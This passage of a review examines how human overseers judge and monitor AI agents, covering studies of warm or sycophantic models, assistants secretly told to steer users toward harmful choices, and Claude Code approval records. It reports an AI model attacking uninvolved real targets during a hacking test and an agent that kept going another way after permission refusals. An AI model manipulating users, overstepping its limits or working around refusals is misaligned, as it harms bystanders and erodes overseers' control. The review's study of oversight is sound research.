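But the results of Shi and colleagues may not apply to larger models. Their models had only about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and small models seem to be more fragile, since the only model in the other experiment that lost general knowledge was also the smallest. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations as the other experiment. Neither team ran a neutral control on the larger models, so it is uncertain how much of the 7.4 points comes from warmth.

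#### Warmth and honesty under pressure

Shi and colleagues also built a training set of 4,803 examples that matched the subjects of their tests. Training for warmth on these examples reduced accuracy on the three factual question sets by less than one point on average, so warmth doesn't have to make a model less accurate about facts.

One test, of honesty, pressures a model to make a false statement and checks whether its response contradicts the belief it gives when asked plainly. Scores on this test did fall after warm training on the matched examples, however, by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. Another version of the training set used the same user questions but varied the tone of the replies by subject: direct for mathematics, firm for users' mistaken opinions, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Models trained on that version scored 7 to 29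 points higher for honesty than the warm ones.

Since the questions were the same, the difference probably comes from the replies' tone and whatever content changed with it. This is better evidence against constant warmth than the paper's title suggests, but it is not conclusive. The honesty test has only 125 questions, and in the larger set of conversations the warm models scored higher on honesty than the neutral ones.

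Warm training didn't make models more accurate about facts in either paper, apart from small gains on individual tests. For an overseer, this matters more than the dispute over causes. A warm manner is therefore no reason to expect a right answer, whether warm training lowers accuracy by seven points or not at all.

### Warmth and sycophancy in current models

The five models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained are from 2024. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight much newer models, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They changed only the models' instructions, so their results don't show what warmth training would do to these models.

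In each test, another AI played a user who put gradual pressure on the model over five messages. For example, a team leader whose colleague has missed a deadline might insist that the delay was deliberate. An AI judge scored sycophancy and support separately. A model was sycophantic if it gave way without new evidence or offered undeserved praise, and it failed on support if it ignored or distorted the user's feelings or overrode the user's choices. A good reply would acknowledge the team leader's frustration and still say that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent.

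With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26 to 64 per cent of the relevant conversations. Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate (26.2 per cent) but failed on support in 26.4 per cent of the conversations that tested support. GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy rate was nearly as low (27.4 per cent), and it failed on support in only 0.9 per cent. A user who took coldness as a sign of candour would be roughly right about Grok but would wrongly suspect the warmer GPT-6-Astra of flattery.

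Different instructions changed the balance:

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: failed on support | GPT-6-Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6-Astra: failed on support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Put accuracy first, with proportionate warmth | 24.9% | 1.8% or less | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

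A model can be both warm and fairly honest, although the balanced instructions left more sycophancy than the strict ones. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the balanced instructions to do well on their own scoring rules, so these instructions may work less well elsewhere.

The conversations also show that a model's first reply is a poor guide to its later ones. Of the sycophantic failures that the judge cited, 94 per cent came after the first reply, so a reviewer who gets a sound answer to one challenging question has learned little about how the agent would respond to a fourth.

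### More errors and more acceptance

If warmth training makes a model wrong more often and a warm style makes people accept more wrong answers, the two effects multiply. In a hypothetical example, the original model is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and a user accepts 40 per cent of its wrong answers and 80 per cent of its right ones. The warm version's error rate rises by the average that Ibrahim and colleagues found, and the user's odds of accepting an answer rise by the same factors as in the quiz experiment with a warm chatbot (2.05 for wrong answers and 1.93 for right ones).

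| | Original model | Warm model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all answers | 20% | 27.4% |
| Share of wrong answers that the user accepts | 40% | 58% |
| Accepted errors, as a share of all answers | 8% | about 16% |
| Share of right answers that the user accepts | 80% | 88.5% |
| Accepted right answers, as a share of all answers | 64% | about 64% |

With the warm model, the user accepts twice as many wrong answers, up from 8 to about 16 per cent of all answers. The user accepts no more right answers in total, because the warm model gives fewer of them, which offsets the larger share that the user accepts.

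The quiz experiment probably overestimated the effect on acceptance. If warmth raised the odds of accepting a wrong answer by only a third, accepted errors would rise to about 13 per cent. If warmth also caused no extra errors, as Shi and colleagues' results might suggest, the figure would rise to only about 9 per cent.

The example could also be too optimistic, because it assumes that users spot a warm model's extra errors as easily as its other errors. Some of the extra errors repeat what the user already believes, and users are likely to accept nearly all of these.

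### Assistants with hidden aims

To test whether a warm manner goes with good intentions, which accuracy tests can't show, researchers need assistants whose aims they know but users don't. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran such an experiment with 233 people. Each participant worked through three imaginary situations, either about money, such as choosing a product, or about emotions, such as handling a conflict. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones.

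Participants discussed their options with one of three assistants. The neutral one aimed to benefit the user. The second had instructions to covertly steer the user towards a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of hidden aim along with a set of psychological tactics to use.

| Result | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to a harmful option (money) | 28% | 61% | 60% |
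| Switched to a harmful option (emotions) | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Found the assistant helpful (money) | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the assistant helpful (emotions) | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive (money) | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive (emotions) | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 36 per cent rather than 28 for the neutral assistant in the money situations. The difference from the other assistants is large with either figure.

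Users gave nearly the same ratings to an assistant that worked for them and one that worked against them. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that an assistant's aims are good, and then finds it helpful. Based on how often users found the neutral assistant and the one with only a hidden aim helpful, that person should become about 91 per cent sure in the financial situations and barely more than 90 per cent sure in the emotional ones.

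Helpfulness and good intentions are different things, and the researchers never asked participants whether the assistant had an ulterior motive, so more of them may have been suspicious than said so. But suspicion is of little use to an overseer if it doesn't change the decision, and many of these participants switched to the harmful option.

The tactics made the assistant more suspicious without making it more effective. The assistant favoured pleasant tactics such as charm, and tried to make the user feel good in 46 per cent of its replies about emotions and 30 per cent of those about money. A pleasant manner can therefore accompany bad aims and even serve them. The researchers didn't measure whether the assistants with hidden aims were warmer than the neutral one.

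People act on an AI's intentions when they know them, as they did in the money game with an AI partner. Like most overseers, the participants in Sabour and colleagues' study had to infer the AI's intentions from a conversation, and they mostly failed.

### Agreement that looks like integrity

People may instead judge an AI's intentions by whether it takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, varied this independently of friendliness. In one of their experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in a personal dispute that Reddit users had judged to be their fault. Each then read an AI's reply, which either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The reply was also either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like.

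People who read the endorsement rated themselves about two points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to apologise or make amends fell by about a point and a half. The warm style had no significant effect on either measure.

In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic version again made people more convinced that they were right, by about one point, and less willing to repair the relationship, by about half a point.

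Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more than the critical one. Across these two experiments, their belief in its capability was 6 to 8 per cent higher and their belief in its integrity 6 to 9 per cent higher. They rated its replies as better and were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when the models were only echoing their views.

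These experiments had no neutral reply, because readers tended to take attempts at neutrality as approval. The higher trust may therefore come partly from dislike of criticism. Real conflicts also have no official right answer, and some participants in the live chats may have been right. The other experiment is more convincing here because outsiders had agreed that the behaviour was wrong.

People might describe both friendliness and agreement as warmth, but friendliness on its own didn't change people's judgements. Agreement changed both their judgements and their belief in the AI's integrity. It raised that belief less when the reply was friendly, which may mean that friendliness can make people discount agreement. That estimate only just reached significance, but it fits the earlier suggestion that praise can look like an attempt to persuade.

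An agent that agrees with a reviewer's plans may therefore seem principled as well as capable. This agreement is weak evidence of either, because a sycophantic agent would agree with any plan.

#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, over concern that the update had made the model more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the case as a sign that the conflict between persona and accuracy already affects deployed systems.

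The case is weak evidence about warmth itself, since an update to a chatbot's personality can change many things at once. It is better evidence about how sycophancy gets detected. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because users like it and come back for more. The update's withdrawal shows that public criticism can lead a developer to act anyway. But such criticism depends on many people noticing the problem, and a milder version of the update might have kept getting good ratings.

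### Answers about harm and actual conduct

An overseer who distrusts an agent's manner might ask it directly whether an action would hurt anyone. A recent incident suggests that even a correct answer can be a poor guide to what the agent will do, though it seems to be better evidence of good intentions than a greeting.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that no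 real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulation and questioned the model about it. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. During the task it often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the targets were part of a simulation. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

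These were hacking tests with the safeguards off, so such behaviour is probably much rarer in ordinary office work. The gap between answers and conduct still matters, because an overseer usually sees far more of an agent's writing than of its actions.

Direct questions are still worth asking, because the model's answers about harm were often correct, even though it acted against them. If the storage agent's reviewer asks whether anybody might need the backups and the answer is yes, the reviewer can refuse the request. But the reviewer can't safely conclude that an agent able to recognise the harm would have avoided it if nobody had asked.

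### The case for a warm assistant

None of this evidence is a reason to make assistants cold, because a warm assistant might help people in ways that tests of single answers would miss. Someone who feels at ease may mention an embarrassing symptom, admit to not understanding a report, or persist with a difficult task. Each of these could lead to a better result than a slightly more accurate answer to a less complete question.

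People who disclose more to a warm assistant may also reveal more feelings, which can change the quality of the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models made more errors, especially when users expressed sadness. A patient might therefore get worse advice from a warm assistant even after giving it better information.

Shi and colleagues found more mixed results when they added emotional sentences to test questions. Honesty under pressure improved in all six model versions they tested, by 5 to 24 points, but accuracy in medical reasoning fell in five. The unmodified Llama model dropped from 43 to 29 per cent on the medical questions, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering.

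The effect of warm instructions also varies between models. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every situation, its accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 73 to 62 per cent. When they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it got its best score. The blanket instruction halved Llama's score in medical reasoning but raised its score in mathematics from 39 to 65 per cent, probably because the long prompt also encouraged it to reason step by step.

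An overseer can't tell from a friendly reply alone which kind of instruction or training produced it. A developer could test a particular assistant, find that its warmth does not harm its accuracy, and publish the results. Those results would give users a good reason to rely on the assistant, but the same scores would be an equally good reason to rely on a terse one.

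## Monitoring experiments: how operators respond to an AI's errors over time

In most of the advice experiments, people never found out whether the AI had been right, so they couldn't learn from its mistakes. Monitoring experiments are closer to an overseer's job because people supervise a system through many trials, see at least some of its failures, and can adjust how closely they watch it. The best-known ones date from the 1990s and early 2000s and used control software or simple decision aids with no conversational manner, so they are mainly evidence about competence.

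### Trust in an automated plant

In 1996, Muir and Moray reported two experiments in which operators ran a simulated industrial process and could leave the automation in control or do the work by hand. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. They used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they distrusted it, and the more they trusted it, the less they monitored it.

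Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. A harmless error can still justify some loss of trust. If the storage agent misstates the size of a backup, for example, that is some evidence of how carefully it reads its data. The reviewer under-relies on the agent only if their trust falls by more than the error justifies.

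Distrust in one function of a component also spread to another function of the same component, but not to separate components or other systems. This makes sense in a plant, where an operator can infer little about the heater from a faulty pump. An AI agent has no such obvious boundaries, because the same model may read logs, add up costs and decide what to delete. A reviewer who catches an arithmetic mistake has to guess which of the agent's other tasks have the same weakness.

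The detailed findings of these experiments are less certain than their influence suggests. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists a 2021 replication with a simulated pasteuriser as failed. But the replication differed from the original partly on which judgement of the system best predicts trust. In the replication, the best predictor was dependability, which is still a judgement of how well a system performs. The participants also used automatic control more than the original operators had.

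In a simulated pasteurisation plant with faulty controllers, operators seemed to choose between automatic and manual control based on both how much they trusted the controllers and how well they thought they could run the plant themselves. So two reviewers with the same opinion of the storage agent may treat its requests differently if only one feels able to sort through the backups by hand.

### Complacency

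An automated system's steady performance can make operators worse at noticing its failures. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the classic demonstration. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to notice.

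For some participants the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group detected substantially fewer of the routine's failures than the variable-reliability group. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

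Checking a reliable system less often can be good calibration, since each check prevents little loss. Good calibration probably doesn't explain the whole result, though, because the constant-reliability conditions included poor automation as well as good. People may have gotten used to the automation's consistent performance and stopped looking for change.

The result also depended on whether participants had other tasks. They may have trusted the routine too much or had too much else to do, and these problems have different remedies. Most people who review permission prompts also have other work, so they are more like the participants who had to fly the plane.

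Complacency doesn't require warmth, since this routine had no manner at all. Muir and Moray linked trust to monitoring, so a friendly manner could add to the problem by raising trust. The quiz experiment with a warm chatbot found no detectable effect of warmth on checking, though participants had only six questions in which to become complacent.

### Aversion after visible errors

People can also react too strongly to a system's errors. In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues reported three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable versions. Explaining why the aid might err restored trust and increased reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

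*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) measured the reaction with real payments. In the first experiment, 361 people used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done relative to their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first went through 15 practice cases, in which they saw how far off their own predictions, the model's, or both were. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

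People who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it. This also happened when participants predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and when the alternative to the model was another person's predictions. The table compares the control group with people who had seen both their own errors and the model's.

| | Business students | Airline passengers (larger experiment) |
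| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error of the model | 23.1 percentile points | 4.4 ranks |
| Average error of the participants | 26.7 percentile points | 8.3 ranks |
| Confidence in the model, control group (out of 5) | 3.04 | 3.75 |
| Confidence in the model after seeing both | 2.63 | 3.36 |
| Confidence in own predictions, control group | 2.70 | 2.92 |
| Confidence in own predictions after seeing both | 2.66 | 2.90 |

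Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors but kept their confidence in themselves after seeing their own larger errors. Across the five experiments, 83 per cent of those who saw both perform saw the model do better overall. Even these people chose the model less often than people who hadn't seen it perform, although the difference wasn't significant in one of the smaller experiments.

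Some of the lost confidence was reasonable. Someone who guessed that every business student was exactly average would miss by about 25 percentile points, and the model did only slightly better. The control group had heard only that "thoughtful analysts" had built a sophisticated model, so people who saw its results had good reason to think less of it. They were wrong, however, to prefer their own predictions, which were worse. Relying on those predictions earned them an average bonus of $1.38 instead of $1.78. The airline results are stronger evidence of a bias, because the model there was good and made only about half as much error as the participants.

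Another of these experiments supports the idea that self-confidence affects reliance. When Dietvorst and colleagues paid participants for predictions within 20 percentile points of the correct answer, rather than holding them to stricter standards, fewer chose the model. Participants were about as confident in the model but more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67). An easy task may therefore lead people to reject an AI's help without changing their opinion of it.

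These experiments can't show whether people would have returned to the model later, because each participant made only one choice, after 10 or 15 rounds of feedback at most. People still often cite the experiments as evidence of lasting aversion. Aversion could well last outside the laboratory, because someone who stops using a system also stops seeing its successes, which might have corrected a low opinion.

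The experiments that found complacency and those that found aversion differed in who had to find the errors, which may explain their seemingly opposite results. In the flight simulation, participants had to notice failures themselves while doing other work, whereas in the prediction tasks, the researchers displayed each error beside the right answer. An overseer may therefore miss most of an agent's errors and still overreact to the few that somebody points out. This fits Irlenbusch's account of the wider literature, in which whether people avoid or prefer algorithms depends on context and is not a fixed trait.

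#### Recent studies of AI

Newer research has added little on how people respond to an AI's errors over time. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) examined six studies of AI, most of which measured trust as an attitude or an intention to use a system. Two of the studies concerned ChatGPT, and neither measured how reliance changed after an error. Six studies are a small sample, but the gap matters because language models' errors are often harder to spot than a wrong number.

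Fike and colleagues report one experiment with deliberate errors, the payment game by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which reliance fell less than reported trust. If this pattern is general, overseers may say they have become wary of an AI but keep approving its output. The example is weak evidence, though, because the published plan was to give each player advice only once, which would leave little opportunity to observe a change after an error.

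The older findings therefore remain the best guide to language-model agents, though the effects may differ in size. A plant controller fails in a limited number of ways that its operator can learn to recognise, whereas a language model can accompany a wrong action with a persuasive explanation, which may hide the error or make it seem excusable.

### Human-like manner and slower loss of trust

A human-like manner may make trust more resistant to errors. In 2016, Ewart de Visser and colleagues compared advice from a computer, an on-screen character and a person. Participants lost trust less readily in the more human-like advisers when the advice proved unreliable, and this difference was larger when participants were more uncertain. Adding human-like attempts to repair trust, such as apologies, largely removed the differences.

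Human-likeness differs from warmth, since a person can be cold, but both include apologies and a conversational tone, which any chatbot can produce. The finding suggests that an AI's manner might have its main effect after something goes wrong, and most experiments on greetings and emojis end before that happens.

Whether slower loss of trust is an improvement depends on what the error shows about the agent's reliability. Suppose an agent normally makes errors in 2 per cent of its outputs, and there is a 5 per cent chance that a recent update has raised the rate to 20 per cent. One error should raise the overseer's estimate of that chance from 5 to about 34 per cent, and a second error in a row should raise it to about 84 per cent.

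An overseer who stays fairly calm after an AI's first error is well calibrated, but one who is still fairly calm after the second is not. In the prediction tasks, where people gave up on a good model too readily, some extra patience would have helped. Patience is harmful when a system has got worse or when operators are already missing most of its failures.

An agent's manner should not affect how operators respond to its errors unless human-like agents fail differently from others. But people may judge the same error differently depending on that manner. Fike and colleagues describe research on trust repair in which users attributed a failure to a temporary external cause and so were slower to stop relying on the system. A sympathetic manner could make such excuses easier to accept, though the experiments on human-like advisers don't establish that this is the mechanism.

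### Warmth and competence in live teams

An overseer may also work alongside an AI as a colleague. *Social perception in Human-AI teams* (Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues, 2023) studied how people receive an AI teammate. In the first of two studies, 536 people watched a video of one of eight AI characters and imagined it joining a team they knew. In the second, teams of two or three people did problem-solving and creativity tasks over video calls, first without an AI and then with "Vero", a virtual teammate that a hidden researcher controlled. The researchers excluded people who suspected that Vero was human, which left 185 in the analysis.

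The researchers varied Vero's contributions by using different scripts. Phrases about the task raised its competence ratings (4.14 out of 5, against 3.50 without them), while phrases about teamwork raised its warmth ratings slightly (3.01 against 2.75). Participants then rated three kinds of acceptance. The table gives the estimated link between each kind of acceptance and one trait, with the other trait held constant.

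| Kind of acceptance | Warmth, videos | Competence, videos | Warmth, live teams | Competence, live teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapting how the team works | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Recognising the AI's expertise | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Accepting the AI as a teammate | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

Warmth and competence were about equally important for adapting to the AI, but competence was much more important for recognising its expertise. In the live teams, the link between warmth and recognised expertise was 0.35, but it fell to nearly zero once the researchers accounted for competence. People who found Vero warm also tended to find it competent, which is consistent with a halo effect.

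Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that people may prefer a "competent jerk" to a "lovable fool" when the teammate is an AI, the reverse of what people commonly prefer in human colleagues. The study questions probably explain part of this result. Recognition of the AI's expertise was measured by agreement with statements such as that it was "surely an expert", which is close to rating its competence a second time. The live study measured acceptance with three questions, two of which were about Vero's ability to complete tasks and its help in achieving the team's goals. The video study instead used questions about whether the AI would be a good teammate and enjoyable to work with, and warmth was more strongly linked to acceptance in that study.

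The live study is more realistic than asking people to imagine a teammate, but it doesn't measure calibrated reliance because it didn't record whether people accepted Vero's good suggestions and rejected its bad ones. Participants also rated warmth, competence and acceptance in the same final survey, so it is uncertain which influenced which. For oversight, the study is most useful as a warning that a team can welcome an AI for its apparent expertise without testing that expertise.

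### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

An agent that deletes a needed backup may have misread the access log, or it may have known that somebody needed the files and deleted them to meet its savings target. The first is a failure of competence and the second a failure of integrity. In research on people, one display of bad intent tends to affect how a person is judged more than one mistake does.

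This asymmetry is reasonable because able people make mistakes fairly often, whereas honest people seldom cheat. The table assumes that a capable agent fails at 5 per cent of its jobs and a less capable one at 20 per cent, and that an honest agent cheats on 0.1 per cent of its opportunities and a dishonest one on 10 per cent. It also assumes that every output was an opportunity to cheat. It starts with even odds and shows how they change over thirty good outputs and then one failure of each kind.

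| Evidence so far | Odds that the agent is capable | Odds that the agent is honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Thirty good outputs | about 173 to 1 | about 23 to 1 |
| Thirty good outputs, then one failure | about 43 to 1 | about 1 to 4 |

After thirty good outputs, an agent that botches one task still looks capable, but a single act of cheating outweighs all thirty. It is therefore reasonable for an overseer to react much more strongly to cheating.

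People may not apply this logic to machines. In the shell-game studies by Christoforakos and colleagues, viewers' trust in the robot's decisions depended more on how well it guessed than on whether it deliberately misled a player.

#### Apology and denial

The best way to repair trust also depends on which of the two kinds of failure occurred. In 2004, Peter Kim and colleagues tested this with a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return in a previous job. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the candidate was accused of lacking knowledge, but a denial worked better when the accusation was of deliberate dishonesty, probably because an apology confirms the bad intent. If later evidence showed that the candidate was guilty, however, it was better to have apologised than to have denied the accusation.

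Sarah Sebo and colleagues tried a similar comparison with a robot in 2019. The robot broke a promise to a human opponent during a competitive game, then presented this as a matter of either competence or integrity and either apologised or denied it. The 82 participants were most likely to retaliate when the robot denied a violation of integrity. This result fits the finding about guilty job candidates better than the main finding about people, which it seems to reverse. The participants had experienced the broken promise themselves, so a denial was hard to believe.

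Restored trust is desirable for an overseer only if the agent has become more reliable or was never at fault. A language model can write a good apology even if the process that caused the error hasn't changed. A denial of bad intent is no better as evidence, since an agent with bad aims would have at least as much reason to write one. After a mistake, overseers should base renewed reliance on evidence that somebody has found and corrected the cause.

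Overseers may also be unsure which kind of failure has happened. In the simulated attacks by Claude Mythos 5, the model often reasoned, wrongly, that its targets weren't real. An overseer could see that as a factual error or as a convenient excuse for pursuing the task. An agent that apologises for "misreading" a log encourages the more forgiving interpretation, which the overseer may have no independent way to check.

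### Track records and intentions

The odds in the example rose to 23 to 1 in favour of honesty only because every output was an opportunity to cheat. Most requests to a storage agent offer no such opportunity. If none of the thirty deletions had involved a file that anyone wanted, the odds that the agent is honest would still be 1 to 1, while the odds that it is capable would have risen to 173 to 1. If one of the thirty had been an opportunity to cheat, the odds of honesty would have risen only to about 1.1 to 1.

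In the classic experiments, the automation failed on a schedule that the researchers had set, and it had no aims that might conflict with the operator's. Operators could reasonably expect it to keep performing as it had before, except when the schedule changed. Li and colleagues note that early models of trust in automation were based on qualities such as reliability and predictability, and that researchers added inferred intentions as the technology advanced.

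A track record can reveal an AI's intentions, but the number of conflicts of interest it includes matters more than its length. In the Coins game, nearly every move gave the AI a chance to gain at the participant's expense, so a few rounds were enough to tell a selfish agent from a considerate one. Similarly, a reviewer can learn more about an agent's aims from ten approvals in which the cheapest option was clearly not what the company wanted than from ten thousand routine ones.

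This evidence is also unreliable if an agent behaves differently when the stakes change. An agent might respect the company's wishes when little money is involved but ignore them when a deletion would save a great deal. Even many small conflicts would then be a poor guide to how it would handle a large one. Operators in monitoring experiments could watch a system fail, lose some trust and supervise it more closely afterwards. Learning this way is much less useful when the first failure that reveals an agent's aims may also be the most harmful.

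## Records of deployed agents: what overseers approve and when they step in

Records of deployed agents cover months of people's real work, whereas laboratory experiments last minutes or hours and participants rarely lose anything of their own if they approve something harmful. The most detailed records concern coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. One such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, used to ask permission before each action unless the user had chosen to approve everything automatically. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default for its individual and team plans.

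### More automatic approval and more interruptions

People give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience with it, but they also interrupt it more. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops), while experienced users did so in about 9 per cent.

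Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. They let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong, while users who approve each action beforehand seldom need to interrupt. If this is right, oversight becomes better targeted with experience, because users spend less attention on harmless commands and more on the direction of the work.

We would also expect these figures if people came to trust the agent and fixed its mistakes afterwards. An agent that runs without approval prompts gets further into a mistake before anybody notices, so interruptions could rise even if nobody watched more closely. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised that experienced users give the agent much more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

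The switch to automatic approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. If it did, users would interrupt at one fixed rate in automatic sessions and another in the rest, however experienced they were. For the overall rate to rise from 5 to 9 per cent as the share of automatic sessions rises from 20 to 40 per cent, they would have to interrupt 21 per cent of turns in automatic sessions and only 1 per cent in the others, which is a very large gap. Experienced users may well watch more closely, or, as Anthropic acknowledges, they may give the agent harder tasks that need more human input.

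The analysis covers accounts opened after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. Such unusually heavy users may also have been more permissive from the start.

Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Others had already got enough help or had changed their minds about what they wanted. None of the five most common reasons was specifically about preventing harm, so the interruption rate mostly measures how often users steer the agent.

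Overseers can often step in late because most of what agents do can be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. But interruption works for errors that unfold slowly, and an agent can delete forty backups in a few seconds, before an overseer has time to react.

#### An independent record

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share them. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5 and 5.2 per cent of turns, and the rate stayed stable over the eight months of data. They objected far more often once a turn had finished, correcting or rejecting the result or reporting a failure after about 46 per cent of prompts.

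The programmers objected about equally often whether the agent wrote nearly all of the final code or only part of it. But an automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines when the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.15 when the two shared the writing and 0.12 when the human wrote it all. People also kept more of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything (65 per cent, against 56 per cent in shared work). Baumann and colleagues caution that this higher share could reflect either better output or less scrutiny. The security results make the second explanation more plausible, although the projects may also have differed.

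Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, provides evidence of better-targeted oversight. Each message from an expert in the subject set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for novices. So some people can delegate more and still recover better from errors. But the model that rated expertise counted correcting the agent as a sign of it, so the result partly reflects how expertise was measured. Expertise here also means knowledge of the subject, which is different from long experience with the agent.

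Each explanation probably applies to some users, but an average across all users can't show how many delegate because they know what to check and how many no longer check at all.

### Why a 97 per cent approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through the prompts by reflex.

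They may, but the rate doesn't prove it. In this hypothetical example, two reviewers each see 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful.

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests refused | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Harmless requests refused | 10 of 980 | 29 of 980 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The careful reviewer, who catches every harmful request, and the inattentive one, who misses 19, both approve 97 per cent of requests. If only 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent, so an approval rate of 97 per cent would suggest too much caution.

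Changes in the approval rate are just as ambiguous. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite an earlier rate of 93 per cent for the same agent. If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate fell by more than half, which could mean that the agent made fewer bad requests or that overseers were less attentive.

The 97 per cent approval rate covers only the requests that still reach a person, so the mix of prompts may also have changed. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Users who have stopped supervising individual actions contribute little or nothing to the approval rate.

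An overseer's refusal doesn't always stop the agent either. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. It may have found an acceptable alternative, but the programmer couldn't tell whether it still respected the limits.

#### Plans and commands

People refuse 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of commands, and this difference is more informative than either rate alone. A general opinion of the agent's ability or aims can't easily explain it, so something about the requests themselves must matter.

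One likely difference is that people have their own preferences about plans. In the sessions analysed in Anthropic's report on expertise, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. A user who rejects a plan may therefore simply want something else, so the rejection doesn't show that they found an error.

Commands can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 31 reports, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Users who approve such a request don't necessarily trust the agent.

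### Dangerous commands in a test

To measure over-reliance, researchers need requests they know are harmful. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. At one point in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run.

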